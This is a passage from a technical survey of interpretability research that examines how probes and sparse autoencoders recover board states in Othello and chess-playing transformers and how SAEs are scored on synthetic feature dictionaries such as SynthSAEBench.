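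The score of 0.00 is a little unfair to the championship model. One rejected continuation out of 30 is enough to fail, and a move can be rejected because its probability falls from 1.1% to 0.9%. A model of human play also has some reason to use the moves that led to a position, since the opening is evidence of how these players play. But Vafa and colleagues ran a second experiment that needs no threshold. They let each model play out games and replaced some of its moves with random legal ones. When they replaced 1% of moves, the championship model produced a fully legal game 66% of the time, and when they replaced 10%, it did so only 5% of the time. The model trained on random games stayed at 97% or above, even when they replaced half its moves.

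The experiment does not show whether the difference came from the kind of games or the amount of data, because random games contain many more unusual positions but the random training set was also far larger than the championship one. Results from chess suggest that training on random games is not always better. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) tested chess models against opponents that tried to provoke an illegal reply. Even an opponent playing random legal moves succeeded in 67% of games against a model trained on 10 million random games, compared with 11% against a model trained on 16 million human games.

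One of Balogh and Jelasity's opponents tested the role of the board by choosing the legal move after which a linear probe's reading of the board was least accurate. If the model picked its moves from that board, this attack should have been effective. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, it worked 54% of the time, less often than random moves did. An opponent that chose the move most likely to draw an illegal reply succeeded in 97% of games. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board plays no causal role in most of their models.

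This result is a poor guide to chess models in general, because the probes read only the last layer, where the model may already have turned the board into a move. Earlier layers could still use the board, and Davis and colleagues' edits did change the moves of a different chess model.

### The board or the legal moves

The last layers of Othello-GPT turn the board into a set of legal moves, so the model may also represent whether a move is legal. Cao and colleagues took positions from games of random legal moves, replaced the next move with an illegal one and trained linear probes on the activation at that move. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.94, meaning that a randomly chosen illegal move had a 94% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen legal one, compared with 50% for guessing.

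A second probe classified each move as legal or as one of three violations: placing a disc on an occupied square, failing to flank anything, or making a move that only the opponent could make. It was correct 78% of the time. It did worst on occupied squares, although this is the easiest violation for a program to catch, since it only has to check whether the square already appears in the record.

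Cao and colleagues then tried to detect violations without any labels. Their detector measures how far the activation travels from one move to the next,

dₜ = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖

where zₜ is the activation at move t. It compares each step with the usual length at that stage of a legal game, and looks for a point where the steps become unusually short. The AUROC was 0.68 overall, with 0.76 for moves that flank nothing and 0.60 for occupied squares. Measuring the steps between SAE latents instead raised the overall figure to about 0.75 for the best of eight designs. At the threshold Cao and colleagues chose for the original detector, it would still flag 37% of legal moves. The drop from 0.94 to 0.68 gives some idea of how much the labels were contributing. Both results are correlations, since nobody has yet edited these activations to see whether the model uses them.

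Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied how trained models generalise to a new task. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a model further on a small number of labelled records, and looked at how it labelled the rest. They repeated this with many random labellings. A model that sorts records by board should give the same label to any two records that reach the same board, and should often give different labels to records that reach different boards. The Othello models instead tended to group records by their set of legal next moves.

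This is consistent with the compression score of 0.98. A model needs the full board to get later moves right, but its final layers may represent little except the legal moves for this turn, and further training probably builds on what is most accessible there. It does affect how to interpret a probe, because the board and the set of legal moves can both be decodable, and an ordinary probe cannot show which of them the model relies on.

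### What kind of answer key the board is

There is also an argument, independent of probes, for treating the board as a fair target. A model that always predicts exactly the legal moves must distinguish between two records that allow different continuations, because its predictions for them must differ at some point. In Othello, such records differ in the board position or in whose turn it is. The board is therefore close to the minimum that any perfect predictor has to track, which may be why Yuan and Søgaard found similar boards in seven different language models.

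The model also seems to have no other linear representation of the board at layer 5. Singh and colleagues removed the probe's directions from the activations after that layer and trained new linear probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, the rate expected from random guessing among three states. So if the model uses a linear representation of the squares at that layer, it is the one the probes found.

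The opposing view is that this argument shows which records a model must tell apart, but not how it tells them apart. Sixty-four separate squares, a smaller set of square and colour vectors, or a collection of lines that could be flanked might all carry the same information. What the model represents need not match the board exactly either. Late in a game, it can ignore the colour of a disc that no later move could affect, and it can represent things that are not on the board, such as which discs have just flipped.

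Both views are partly right. For the model trained on random games, the board is a good guide to the information in the activations, and the success of edits shows that the model uses that information. The board is a less reliable guide to the features themselves. A method that recovers the squares has found something the model uses, but a method that recovers lines or legal moves instead may have done so too.

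## Chess and Othello: scoring sparse autoencoders against the board

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels for the squares of a board. If an SAE trained on Othello-GPT still produced a latent for "D5 is mine", this would be good evidence that SAEs can find what a model represents. Researchers began looking for such latents in 2024. At first they found very few, and they disagreed about whether the problem was the SAE or the list of squares.

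### Nine squares out of 180

In early 2024, a group of researchers trained their own Othello-GPT, and then an SAE with 1,024 latents on its layer-6 activations. The group first used linear probes to test for 192 facts in the activations, three for each of the 64 squares ("mine", "yours" or "empty"). The probes found 180 of them, and the 12 they missed all concern the four centre squares. The group then counted how many of the 180 had a single latent that could detect them.

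A probe or latent passed if its AUROC was above 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is convenient for comparing very different detectors because it requires no threshold and does not depend on how rare the property is. But it can overstate how well a detector works. A latent that catches 80% of the real cases and gives false alarms on 10% of the other positions could easily have an AUROC above 0.9. If the property holds in a tenth of all positions, more than half of that latent's detections are wrong.

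Only 9 of the 180 facts had a latent that passed. All nine were about whether a square is empty, which is the easiest thing to know about a square, because any square outside the centre is empty until its token appears in the move list. The best latent for which player's disc is on a square scored 0.86, but it was for a corner, where discs never flip. Away from the corners, the best score was 0.83. The SAE therefore recovered almost none of the facts that require keeping track of flips.

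The setup had several weaknesses. The model was trained on 640,000 games, compared with 20 million for the original Othello-GPT, and about 5% of its moves were illegal, compared with 0.01%. The probes mislabelled 10% of squares. The SAE was trained on only 100,000 games and had *tied* weights, so its encoder and decoder shared the same directions. Tied weights are a handicap under superposition. When feature directions overlap, a detector has to cancel interference from the other features, so the best direction for detecting a feature differs from the feature's own direction.

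The group raised the count from 9 to 33 by untying the weights and trying other layers. Untying helped only a little, and the best results came from the early-middle layers. A second team had trained SAEs on layer 6 of the original Othello-GPT and got a result similar to the initial 9, so the first group's weaker model is probably not the main reason for the low count.

### The dispute over the list of squares

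Some critics thought the test was at fault. As one put it, "you don't get to pick the ontology", meaning that a researcher can't decide in advance which categories a model uses. Unsupervised methods are useful because they can find categories nobody expected, so it seems odd to penalize them for doing so.

One latent illustrates the critics' point well. It was strongly active when the five squares from F2 to F6 all held white discs, and more weakly active when the neighbouring squares E2 to E6 did. Lines of discs matter a great deal in Othello, and the latent is easy to describe, but it received no credit in the test.

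The group replied that the result was worrying even if the critics were right. If a model has some concepts that people understand and others that are alien to them, an SAE might return plenty of interpretable latents and still miss the human concepts. Someone using it to inspect a powerful AI system would see sensible latents and no sign that the one they cared about was missing.

The reply holds up because nobody had to assume that the squares were there. Probes could read them, and edits along the probes' directions change Othello-GPT's moves. An SAE that misses the squares is a poor tool for checking whether a model represents a particular concept. But the nine matches are weak evidence that the SAE misdescribed the model, since edits to squares don't show that the model stores each square as a separate feature.

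### Why a sparsity penalty favours combinations

An SAE may merge squares even when the model keeps them apart. Suppose the model represents "D4 is mine" and "D5 is mine" by two perpendicular directions of length one, v₁ and v₂, each with strength 1. When both are true, the activation contains v₁ + v₂. An SAE can reproduce this in two ways:

- with two latents, one per square, each with strength 1. The sparsity penalty is 1 + 1 = 2.
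- with one latent for the combination. Decoder directions must have length one, so its direction is (v₁ + v₂)/√2 and its strength is √2. The penalty is about 1.41.

Replacing k single-square latents with one combined latent leaves the reconstruction unchanged, but reduces the penalty from k to √k and the number of active latents from k to one.

But an SAE's dictionary fills up quickly if each combination of square states gets its own latent. Two squares with three states each need 6 latents if each state gets its own, or 9 if each combination does. Five squares need 15 or 243. An SAE should therefore learn latents for only the combinations that occur often, such as runs of discs of one colour. A latent for a run may simply reflect how often the run occurs, so it doesn't prove that the model represents runs.

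This problem is worse when an SAE is set to use few active latents. Thirty moves into an Othello game, there are 34 discs on the board. An SAE that gave every disc its own latent would need 34 active latents for that position, even if it left the empty squares to be inferred.

### A chess model and a list of board facts

Karvonen and colleagues designed a test that gives SAEs credit for representing combinations of squares as well as single squares. They trained more than 500 SAEs on layer 6 activations from each of two models, Othello-GPT and a chess model. Each SAE had 4,096 or 8,192 latents.

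The chess model comes from *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, by Karvonen (2024). It has the same shape as Othello-GPT, with 8 layers and activations of 512 numbers, but it learned from 16 million human games on the website Lichess. Its input is the usual written record of a game, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", one character at a time. "Nf3" means a knight moves to f3. The record usually leaves out the square a piece came from, and it doesn't name captured pieces.

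Human games also contain information that random Othello games don't, such as how skilled the players are. Karvonen found that the model estimates this skill, because strong and weak players make different moves. Adding a "skill" direction to its activations raised its win rate by a factor of up to 2.6. A good SAE for this model should presumably find features related to skill, but a score based only on facts about the board would not count them.

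The board is undefined partway through a move, for example after the "f" in "Nf3", so Karvonen and colleagues used only the activations at the full stop before each of White's moves. This also keeps the point of view constant, because "mine" then always means White.

The answer key is a set of *board state properties*, each a function g that takes a board and returns 1 or 0. Chess has 768 properties, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece (six white, six black) on each of the 64 squares. Othello has 128, one for each player's discs on each square. Neither game has properties for empty squares, so the easy facts that made up all nine matches in the earlier test don't count toward the score here.

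For chess there are also about 140 strategy properties. Half of them cover which squares the opponent attacks, and most of the others cover which squares the player can legally move to. A dozen are single facts, such as whether the player is in check, whether there is a *fork* (one piece attacks several others at once), or whether there is a *pin* (a piece can't move without exposing its own king to capture).

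### Where the strategy concepts come from

Many of these concepts come from a study of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) defined a concept as any function of the position. They took some concepts from parts of the scoring formula in Stockfish, a conventional chess program, and wrote 116 more, including forks, pins and pawn structures. They trained linear probes for every concept at every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training.

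AlphaZero receives the board itself as input, unlike the chess model, so a probe that finds a knight on f3 in its activations may only be recovering the input. As a control, McGrath and colleagues trained the same probes on the raw input. Many concepts were easier to predict from the network's layers than from the input, so the network must have done some of the computation. A second control used random numbers as targets, to check that the probes could not fit arbitrary targets. The probes usually predicted the concepts well but not perfectly, and McGrath and colleagues point out that probes measure only correlation.

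The AlphaZero study showed that it is reasonable to look for human chess concepts in a network that plays chess. But AlphaZero was trained to play well, while the chess model was trained only to predict the next moves of human players on Lichess, so the chess model may never have learned some of the same concepts.

### Coverage

*Coverage* measures how well individual latents match individual properties. A latent's activation is a number, so Karvonen and colleagues first turn it into a yes or no. A latent is "on" if its activation exceeds a fraction t of the highest value it reaches anywhere in the data:

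onᵢ(x) = 1 if zᵢ(x) > t · max zᵢ, and 0 otherwise

For each property, they compute the F1 score of every latent and keep only the best. Coverage is the average of these best scores over the set G of properties:

coverage = (1/|G|) Σ_g maxᵢ F1(onᵢ, g)

They repeat this for t from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 and report the best result. A score of 1 means that every property has a latent that detects it perfectly.

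One chess latent shows why the threshold matters, because it detects a white knight on f3 at a low threshold and both that knight and a black bishop on g4 at a high one. When the latent is active at all, there is a 98% chance that the knight is there and a 79% chance that the bishop is. The chance for the knight rises to 100% when the latent is above 20% of its maximum, and the chance for the bishop rises to 98% when it is above half its maximum.

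Other researchers have taken up the measure. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025), for instance, uses coverage of the same 768 chess properties.

### Board reconstruction

*Board reconstruction* measures how much of the board the latents reveal together. It has two steps.

1. On 1,000 games, find every latent that is a *high-precision* detector of some property, meaning that the property holds at least 95% of the time when the latent is on. One latent can qualify for several properties.
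2. On 1,000 other games, predict that a property holds if any of its high-precision latents is on, and that it doesn't hold otherwise. Compare the predicted board with the real one, using F1.

In symbols, the prediction for property g is

ĝ(x) = 1 if onᵢ(x) = 1 for any latent i with precision ≥ 0.95 for g, and 0 otherwise

and the reconstruction score is the average F1 over the test positions. The 95% is a somewhat arbitrary cut-off. Karvonen and colleagues stress that other rules for turning latents into a board might give quite different results.

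Suppose a white knight is on f3 in 100 positions. In 30 of them there is also a white pawn on e4 and a white bishop on c4, and one latent is on in exactly those 30. Every time it is on, there is a knight on f3, so its precision for "knight on f3" is 1. Its recall is only 0.3, which gives

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.3 / (1 + 0.3) = 0.46

Now suppose that three more latents respond to three other arrangements with a knight on f3, and together they detect the remaining 70 positions with no false positives. If none of them has a recall above 0.3, coverage for this property is still 0.46, because it counts only the best latent. Reconstruction uses all four latents and predicts the knight correctly every time, so its F1 is 1.

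A latent can also score well on coverage but contribute nothing to reconstruction. For example, a latent that is active in every position with the property and has 94% precision gets an F1 of 0.97 for coverage, but it is excluded from reconstruction because the precision cut-off is 95%.

Errors add up under this rule too. Four latents might all be right about the same 19 positions and each be wrong about one other position, different for each latent. Each latent then has a precision of 0.95, but together they are right about 19 positions and wrong about 4, which gives a precision of 0.83.

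### The results

The table shows Karvonen and colleagues' best scores for pieces on squares. The random-weight model has the same design as the trained one but has not been trained.

| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on random-weight model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
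| Linear probe on trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

We would expect these high reconstruction scores and moderate coverage if many latents represent arrangements of several pieces. Karvonen and colleagues found many that do, such as one for a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3. This also explains how an Othello SAE can rebuild 95% of the board (by F1) when the earlier test had matched only 33 of 180 facts. The earlier SAE probably also contained most of the information about the board, spread over latents that the test could not count.

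The random-weight model is a useful control. Heap and colleagues found that automated interpretability scores on ordinary text often failed to distinguish SAEs on trained models from SAEs on random ones. The board scores distinguish them clearly, so the SAEs are finding something the models learned that isn't in the text alone.

The figures are less precise than they look. Each is the best score among several hundred SAEs, and the best coverage and best reconstruction may come from different SAEs. The paper also reports lower best scores for the same chess properties in its comparison with the strategy concepts, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction.

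The Othello coverage score has a more serious problem. Cao and colleagues, who used the same evaluation code in 2026, noticed that the code leaves out the 64 properties for empty squares but still divides by 192, so the highest possible score is 128/192, or 0.67. They left their own scores uncorrected to keep them comparable with the original ones, which implies that the published 0.52 has the same fault. If so, the average best F1 over the 128 properties that count is about 0.78. The probe's 0.99 is above the 0.67 maximum, so it can't have been calculated the same way, and the table greatly exaggerates the gap between SAEs and probes on Othello coverage.

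The same correction would raise the random-weight score from 0.27 to about 0.41. A detector that is always on would score nearly as high, about 0.38, on a typical disc property, because such a property holds in a little under a quarter of positions. When the properties are common, the minimum coverage score is therefore well above zero.

### Check, en passant and pins

Averages hide a lot of variation between concepts, as these scores for single strategy properties show.

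| Property | Linear probe | SAE reconstruction | SAE coverage | SAE coverage, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| En passant capture available | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Player may still castle kingside | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Player can give check | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
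| Pin | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

En passant is a pawn capture that is possible only immediately after an opposing pawn has advanced two squares and landed beside one of the player's own pawns. The move is rare and technical, so it is impressive that an unsupervised method produced a latent for it. The random-weight score of 0.06 shows that the latent does not just pick up an obvious pattern in the text.

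The SAE scores only 0.20 on pins, but even a linear probe trained on the right answers reaches only 0.67. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent pins linearly, and it may not represent them at all. An SAE can't find a direction that isn't there, so the low score is weak evidence of a flaw in the SAE, and the same is true for forks.

The SAE does much worse on whether the player can give check. The probe reaches 0.93, so the information is available in a linear form, but the best latent reaches 0.54, hardly better than the 0.52 on the random-weight model. Reconstruction is lower still because latents rarely detect this property with 95% precision.

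The queen's high score is uninteresting because a random-weight model does almost as well. Queens tend to disappear as the game goes on, and a move's place in the record shows how far the game has gone. Castling is marked in the record ("O-O"), so a random-weight model can do fairly well on that too.

### Answers that leak from the text

Karvonen and colleagues found a similar problem with the pieces. Most pieces stay on their starting squares for the first several moves of a game, so anything that indicates "this is early in the record" is a decent detector of "white rook on a1".

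To measure the effect, they used an SAE trained on the first layer of the chess model, where probes find very little information about the board. Its reconstruction score was 0.52 with pieces on their starting squares included, but only 0.01 without them. All the main results therefore leave those pieces out. Excluding them lowered the layer 6 linear probe's score only from 0.99 to 0.98.

This shows how a test can go wrong even when every label is correct, because the SAE could get half of the score without using the board state.

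The perfect score for check has a similar weakness. In the written record, a move that gives check ends in a plus sign, as in "Nd4+". In *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, a short project on one of the published SAEs, Kutasov and Steinberg looked at 30 latents that counted as perfect detectors of check. When they deleted the plus sign and left the move unchanged, these latents almost never activated, although the player was still in check.

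The model itself could detect check to some extent without the plus sign. When the record stopped just before the sign, the model predicted it correctly about 97% of the time. Removing the sign reduced the share of its moves that were legal from nearly 100% to about 60%, but Kutasov and Steinberg argue that a model with no information that it was in check would have done worse. Some part of the activations other than the 30 latents must have carried that information.

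This result calls for caution, because normal games never record a check without the plus sign. In training, a missing sign was reliable evidence that there was no check, so the input here was contradictory. But the result does mean that an F1 of 1.00 for "the player is in check" is also an F1 of 1.00 for "the last move ended in a plus sign". The random-weight control did not reveal this, as its coverage was only 0.13. Presumably a random network doesn't carry a character forward to the full stop a few tokens later, as a trained one can learn to do.

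Many of the check latents responded to particular kinds of check, such as an attack by a knight or an attack from the side by a rook or queen. When Kutasov and Steinberg raised the activations of all 30 latents, the model became much more likely to begin its move with "K" for king, as a player in check often would. This worked better than the SAE-based edits of Davis and colleagues, which had almost no effect on another chess model, but making a model more likely to move its king is easier than removing a particular piece from its representation of the board.

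### Comparing training methods with p-annealing

The board scores were meant for comparing SAEs, and Karvonen and colleagues tried them out on a new training method of their own. The standard penalty, the sum of the latents' activations, punishes strong activations more than weak ones. *p-annealing* moves gradually from this sum towards a plain count of active latents. It uses the penalty

λ (z₁ᵖ + z₂ᵖ + … + zₙᵖ)

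and lowers p from 1 to 0.2 in the course of training. At p = 1 this is the standard penalty. As p approaches 0, every active latent costs about the same.

At p = 1, a latent with an activation of 4 is penalized 16 times as much as one with an activation of 0.25. At p = 0.2, the penalties are 1.32 and 0.76, a ratio of only 1.7. The lower p leaves little pressure to shrink large activations below their proper value. It also penalizes weak activations relatively more, so more of them go to zero.

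Starting with a low p doesn't work well, because training easily gets stuck in a poor solution. Training therefore keeps p at 1 for the first 10,000 steps. Changing p also changes the size of the penalty, so after each step the method rescales λ:

new λ = λ × (sum of zᵖ with the old p) / (sum of zᵖ with the new p)

computed over recent batches. This keeps the overall pressure towards sparsity roughly constant.

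The main alternative was the *Gated* SAE, which calculates which latents are active separately from how strongly they activate. It also avoids shrinking the activations, but needs 50% more computation each time it runs. On the usual proxy metrics, L0 and loss recovered, p-annealed SAEs were about as good as Gated ones, though the Gated SAEs recovered slightly more of the model's loss in places. Both beat the standard SAE. But Karvonen and colleagues report a clear advantage for p-annealing on the board scores.

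SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents also looked equally good on the proxy metrics, L0 and loss recovered, but the larger ones had higher coverage and reconstruction at the same L0. Karvonen and colleagues had expected larger dictionaries to be better, so they count this in favour of their scores. This argument is reasonable but not strong, since the scores are the only evidence that the larger dictionaries are better.

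These results don't fit neatly with the idea that sparsity makes SAEs merge squares. A larger dictionary has more room for combinations, and p-annealing strengthens the incentive to form them. At p = 0.2, the penalty for two separate latents of strength 1 is still 2, while the penalty for the combined latent falls from 1.41 to 1.07. Both changes should therefore have lowered coverage, but they raised it. Merging may still happen, but at these sizes other effects evidently matter more.

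The board scores are consistent with the proxies on which SAEs to choose. As L0 rises, loss recovered improves quickly and then levels off, and the best board scores occur around the bend. Researchers already preferred SAEs from that region because their latents seemed easiest to interpret.

Later comparisons have been less encouraging. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested a design in which nested parts of the dictionary must each reconstruct the activation on their own. On the two chess scores, this design did not differ significantly from standard, p-annealed, Gated and TopK SAEs up to an L0 of about 150, and it fell slightly behind them above that. An L0 of 150 is very high for activations of 512 numbers, so probably only the lower range matters. Any ranking of designs on a board game may not hold for text.

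Cao and colleagues compared eight SAE designs on Othello at similar L0 values, between 184 and 260, and found that reconstruction ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. L0 is therefore a poor guide to quality. The results do not cleanly rank the designs, however, because five of the SAEs came from the original collection and the other three were the team's own, trained on activations they had first rescaled.

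### The highest score an SAE could reach

In Othello, coverage is divided by the wrong number, which limits how high it can go. But even with the right divisor, nobody knows what a perfect SAE would score. A coverage of 1 requires a separate latent for every property on the list, and the model may not have a separate feature for each.

The linear probes' scores of 0.98 and 0.99 don't show whether the model represents individual pieces or arrangements of pieces, because a probe can recover a single piece from features that represent arrangements. If the model does represent arrangements, coverage could rank the SAEs in the wrong order, since an SAE that split the arrangements into separate pieces would score higher but describe the model less accurately.

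Reconstruction avoids this problem because it counts any arrangement that reliably implies a piece on a square, but it can reward memorisation. A latent that is active only for one memorised position has perfect precision for every piece in that position. Testing on separate games reduces the benefit of memorising, but human games repeat the same openings very often. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend looking for SAEs that score well on both measures.

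*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) favors SAEs over linear probes, rather than treating probes as the standard to aim for. It compares the two on Othello-GPT and argues that SAEs separate out features built from several parts, while probes mostly find whatever helps with classification. On this view, a low coverage score could be a good sign.

Coverage looks for a latent that fits each fact on the list. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, reversed this by using decision trees to find a rule that fits each latent, drawing on about 700 yes-or-no facts about the board and the recent moves. The small model played on a 6×6 board, and replacing its activations with the SAE's reconstructions hardly affected its accuracy.

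In the first layer, 35.8% of the latents had a rule with an F1 above 0.99. The share fell at every layer, to 6.8% in the last. Zhang trained the trees on equal numbers of active and inactive examples, which makes high F1 scores easier to reach for rarely active latents. The decline is still hard to dismiss, and it fits the earlier finding that latents for single squares are more common in the middle of Othello-GPT than near the end.

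Many of the perfect rules were very simple. One latent was active until somebody played on a certain square, then stayed off for the rest of the game. Zhang describes it as tracking the move list, but it could equally be called a latent for an empty square, like the nine in the first test. Both descriptions give the same F1 score because a square outside the centre is empty exactly as long as nobody has played there.

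Zhang concluded that 13–20% of the units respond to something missing from the list of facts. This is a sizeable gap for a list of 700 facts about a game as simple as Othello on a small board. A complete list would be much harder to write for chess. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a follow-up to the AlphaZero study, found that AlphaZero's games contain patterns that are absent from human games. New concepts had to be extracted from the network with an unsupervised search before they could be taught to four leading grandmasters.

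## Synthetic activations: recovering a dictionary that the experimenter wrote

When a sparse autoencoder (SAE) scores badly on a test of chess-board facts, the problem may be the choice of facts rather than the SAE. Synthetic data removes this doubt. The experimenter writes a dictionary of feature directions, decides which features *fire* (are active) on each sample, adds up their directions and trains an SAE on the sums. Because the true features are known, an SAE that finds other directions has failed. But the sums don't come from a neural network, so they may not resemble a real model's activations.

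### From toy models to a benchmark

The method comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which trained tiny networks to compress a list of sparse features into fewer dimensions and rebuild the list. When few enough features fired at once, the networks stored the features in superposition. Those networks learned the feature directions during training, whereas in tests of SAEs the experimenter chooses them.

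Such tests can be very small. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) used 50 features in 40 dimensions. It found that an SAE's directions overlapped least with one another when its L0 roughly matched the number of features that fired. The amount of overlap is therefore a useful hint for choosing L0 on a real model, where the true number is unknown.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) write in *SynthSAEBench* that nearly all work on new SAE designs includes some synthetic experiment. But many of these experiments have fewer than ten independent features, and each team builds its own data, so the results are hard to compare. They designed SynthSAEBench to be a large, shared alternative.

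### How SynthSAEBench makes an activation

The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The generator works as follows.

1. Draw 16,384 random vectors of 768 numbers, scale them to length one and nudge them apart slightly. These are the true directions d₁, d₂ and so on. They still overlap: on average, a feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour (0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction).
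2. Give each feature a base firing rate. The rates are *Zipfian*, like the frequencies of words, with a few very common features and a long tail of rare ones. They run from 40% of samples down to 0.05%.
3. For each sample, draw a number gᵢ from a standard bell curve for every feature. The feature fires if gᵢ is above a threshold that gives the right rate. For a rate of 5%, the threshold is 1.64.
4. Give each firing feature a strength cᵢ, on average between 4 and 5.
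5. Apply the hierarchy. There are 128 trees, each with one feature at the root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren, which makes 10,880 features in all. A child can fire only if its parent does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Siblings exclude each other, so if several would fire, the generator keeps one at random. A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's.
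6. Add everything up, with a constant vector b:

a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b

About 34 features fire in the average sample.

The correlations enter in step 3, because the generator does not draw the g's independently. It computes each one as

gᵢ = Fᵢ₁ε₁ + … + Fᵢ,₂₅ε₂₅ + √δᵢ ηᵢ

where all features share the 25 random numbers ε in a given sample, and ηᵢ belongs to feature i alone. Features with similar F's tend to fire together. With the standard settings, the correlation between two g's is typically only about 0.05 in size, so the hierarchy is a much stronger source of co-occurrence. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso likewise suspect that the hierarchy and the overlap between directions drown out the effect of the correlations.

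The hierarchy would also make children far too rare, since a child is active only if both its own draw and its parent's succeed. The generator compensates by raising each child's rate in step 3, and it also corrects for siblings that exclude each other.

The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect a language model to have more features than any SAE has latents. In his later audit of SAE benchmarks, Chanin assumes that such an SAE learns roughly the 4,096 most common features.

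### Scoring directions and scoring detections

With the true dictionary in hand, the experimenter can check whether the SAE's directions are right. The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) pairs each latent with a different true feature, choosing the pairs so that the total similarity is as high as possible. It then averages the similarity over the pairs:

MCC = (1 / min(L, N)) × Σ |wⱼ · dᵢ|

L is the number of latents, N is the number of features, and the sum runs over the matched pairs of a latent's direction wⱼ and a feature's direction dᵢ. Both directions have length one, so their dot product is their cosine similarity. One-to-one matching prevents ten copies of the same latent from all being credited for the same feature. The average covers only 4,096 pairs, so the SAE isn't penalized for the 12,288 features it has no room for.

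The experimenter also knows when each feature fired, so they can test the latents as detectors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compare each latent with the feature closest to it in direction, count the latent as on whenever its activation is above zero, and average the F1 scores over all latents. Because they average over latents, a feature that has no latent doesn't lower the score, unlike in the chess tests, where coverage was computed by finding the best latent for each property.

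### Two features, one latent

An SAE can reconstruct activations almost perfectly and still have the wrong directions. Take two perpendicular features, v₁ and v₂, which always fire with strength 1. In 1,000 samples they fire together 98 times, and each fires alone twice. Suppose that the SAE has a single latent for them, pointing along their sum:

u = (v₁ + v₂)/√2

When both features fire, the latent reproduces the activation exactly, with strength √2. When only one fires, the latent's smallest possible squared error is 0.5. That happens four times, for a total squared error of 2. The total squared variation around the mean is 180, so the latent explains 98.9% of the variance.

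But its cosine similarity with each feature is 1/√2, or 0.71, so anyone who requires a similarity of 0.8 would conclude that the SAE has found neither feature. Yet a latent can fire at the right times even if it points in the wrong direction. This one is on in 102 samples, 100 of which contain v₁, which gives it an F1 of 0.99 as a detector of v₁.

Adding a second latent may not help, because the usual sparsity penalty is lower for one merged latent than for two separate ones, as with neighbouring squares in Othello. If the two features always fire together, the data contain only their sum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, points out that no unsupervised reconstruction objective can then reliably separate them without further assumptions.

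Mixing can occur without the penalty. *Feature Hedging* (2025) examined an SAE with one latent and two features, where the second feature never fires without the first. The reconstruction error by itself was lowest when the latent pointed between the first feature and the sum of the two. This matters for SynthSAEBench, which has thousands of features in such parent-child relationships and fewer latents than features.

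SAEs can also fail to recover the dictionary without merging features. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 standard SAEs on 256 features in 64 dimensions, some of them nested in pairs. In theory, the best solution for a single nested pair is to merge it. None of the SAEs had merged latents under a strict definition, but none recovered the dictionary either. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the typical feature had a best match of only 0.5 to 0.7. Training for twice as long made no difference in the setting where he tried it.

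The SAEs could do this because their activations were not sparse. Only four to eight features were active in the average sample, but the SAEs used at least 75 latents and often more than 100. With more active latents than dimensions, even badly chosen directions can add up to nearly the right vector. The result is mainly a warning about the standard design, which penalizes the sum of activations. Designs that directly fix L0, the number of active latents, cannot make up for bad directions by activating more latents.

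### The best reconstruction and the best features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five designs on SynthSAEBench at L0 values from 15 to 45. Three of them were the standard SAE, *BatchTopK*, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch so that some samples can have more active latents than others, and *JumpReLU*, which learns a separate threshold for each latent. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed almost equally well, as they do on language models. Of the remaining two designs, one performed best of the five and the other worst.

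A *Matryoshka* SAE reconstructs each activation four times, using its first 128 latents, its first 512, its first 2,048 and all 4,096. Training minimises the sum of the four errors. Because one reconstruction uses only the first 128 latents, those latents tend to learn common, general features. This works against *absorption*, where the latent for "dog" also learns the direction for "animal" and the "animal" latent stops firing on dogs. Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1, about 0.88, and the best MCC, about 0.78, but their explained variance was poor.

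A *Matching Pursuit* SAE had the best explained variance and poor scores on the features. It has no separate encoder, and picks its latents one at a time:

1. Start with the whole activation as the remainder.
2. Find the latent whose direction has the largest projection on the remainder.
3. Subtract that projection, and go back to step 2 until k steps are done.

A standard encoder computes all the latents in one pass, so it can't adjust each latent for what the others explain. Matching Pursuit picks latents one at a time and accounts for what the earlier ones explained, which should be an advantage. But each step can use any direction that reduces the remaining error, even if the corresponding feature didn't fire.

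To test this, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the same features and varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between the features. More overlap raised the explained variance for Matching Pursuit, even as its MCC and F1 fell, but lowered the explained variance for the other designs.

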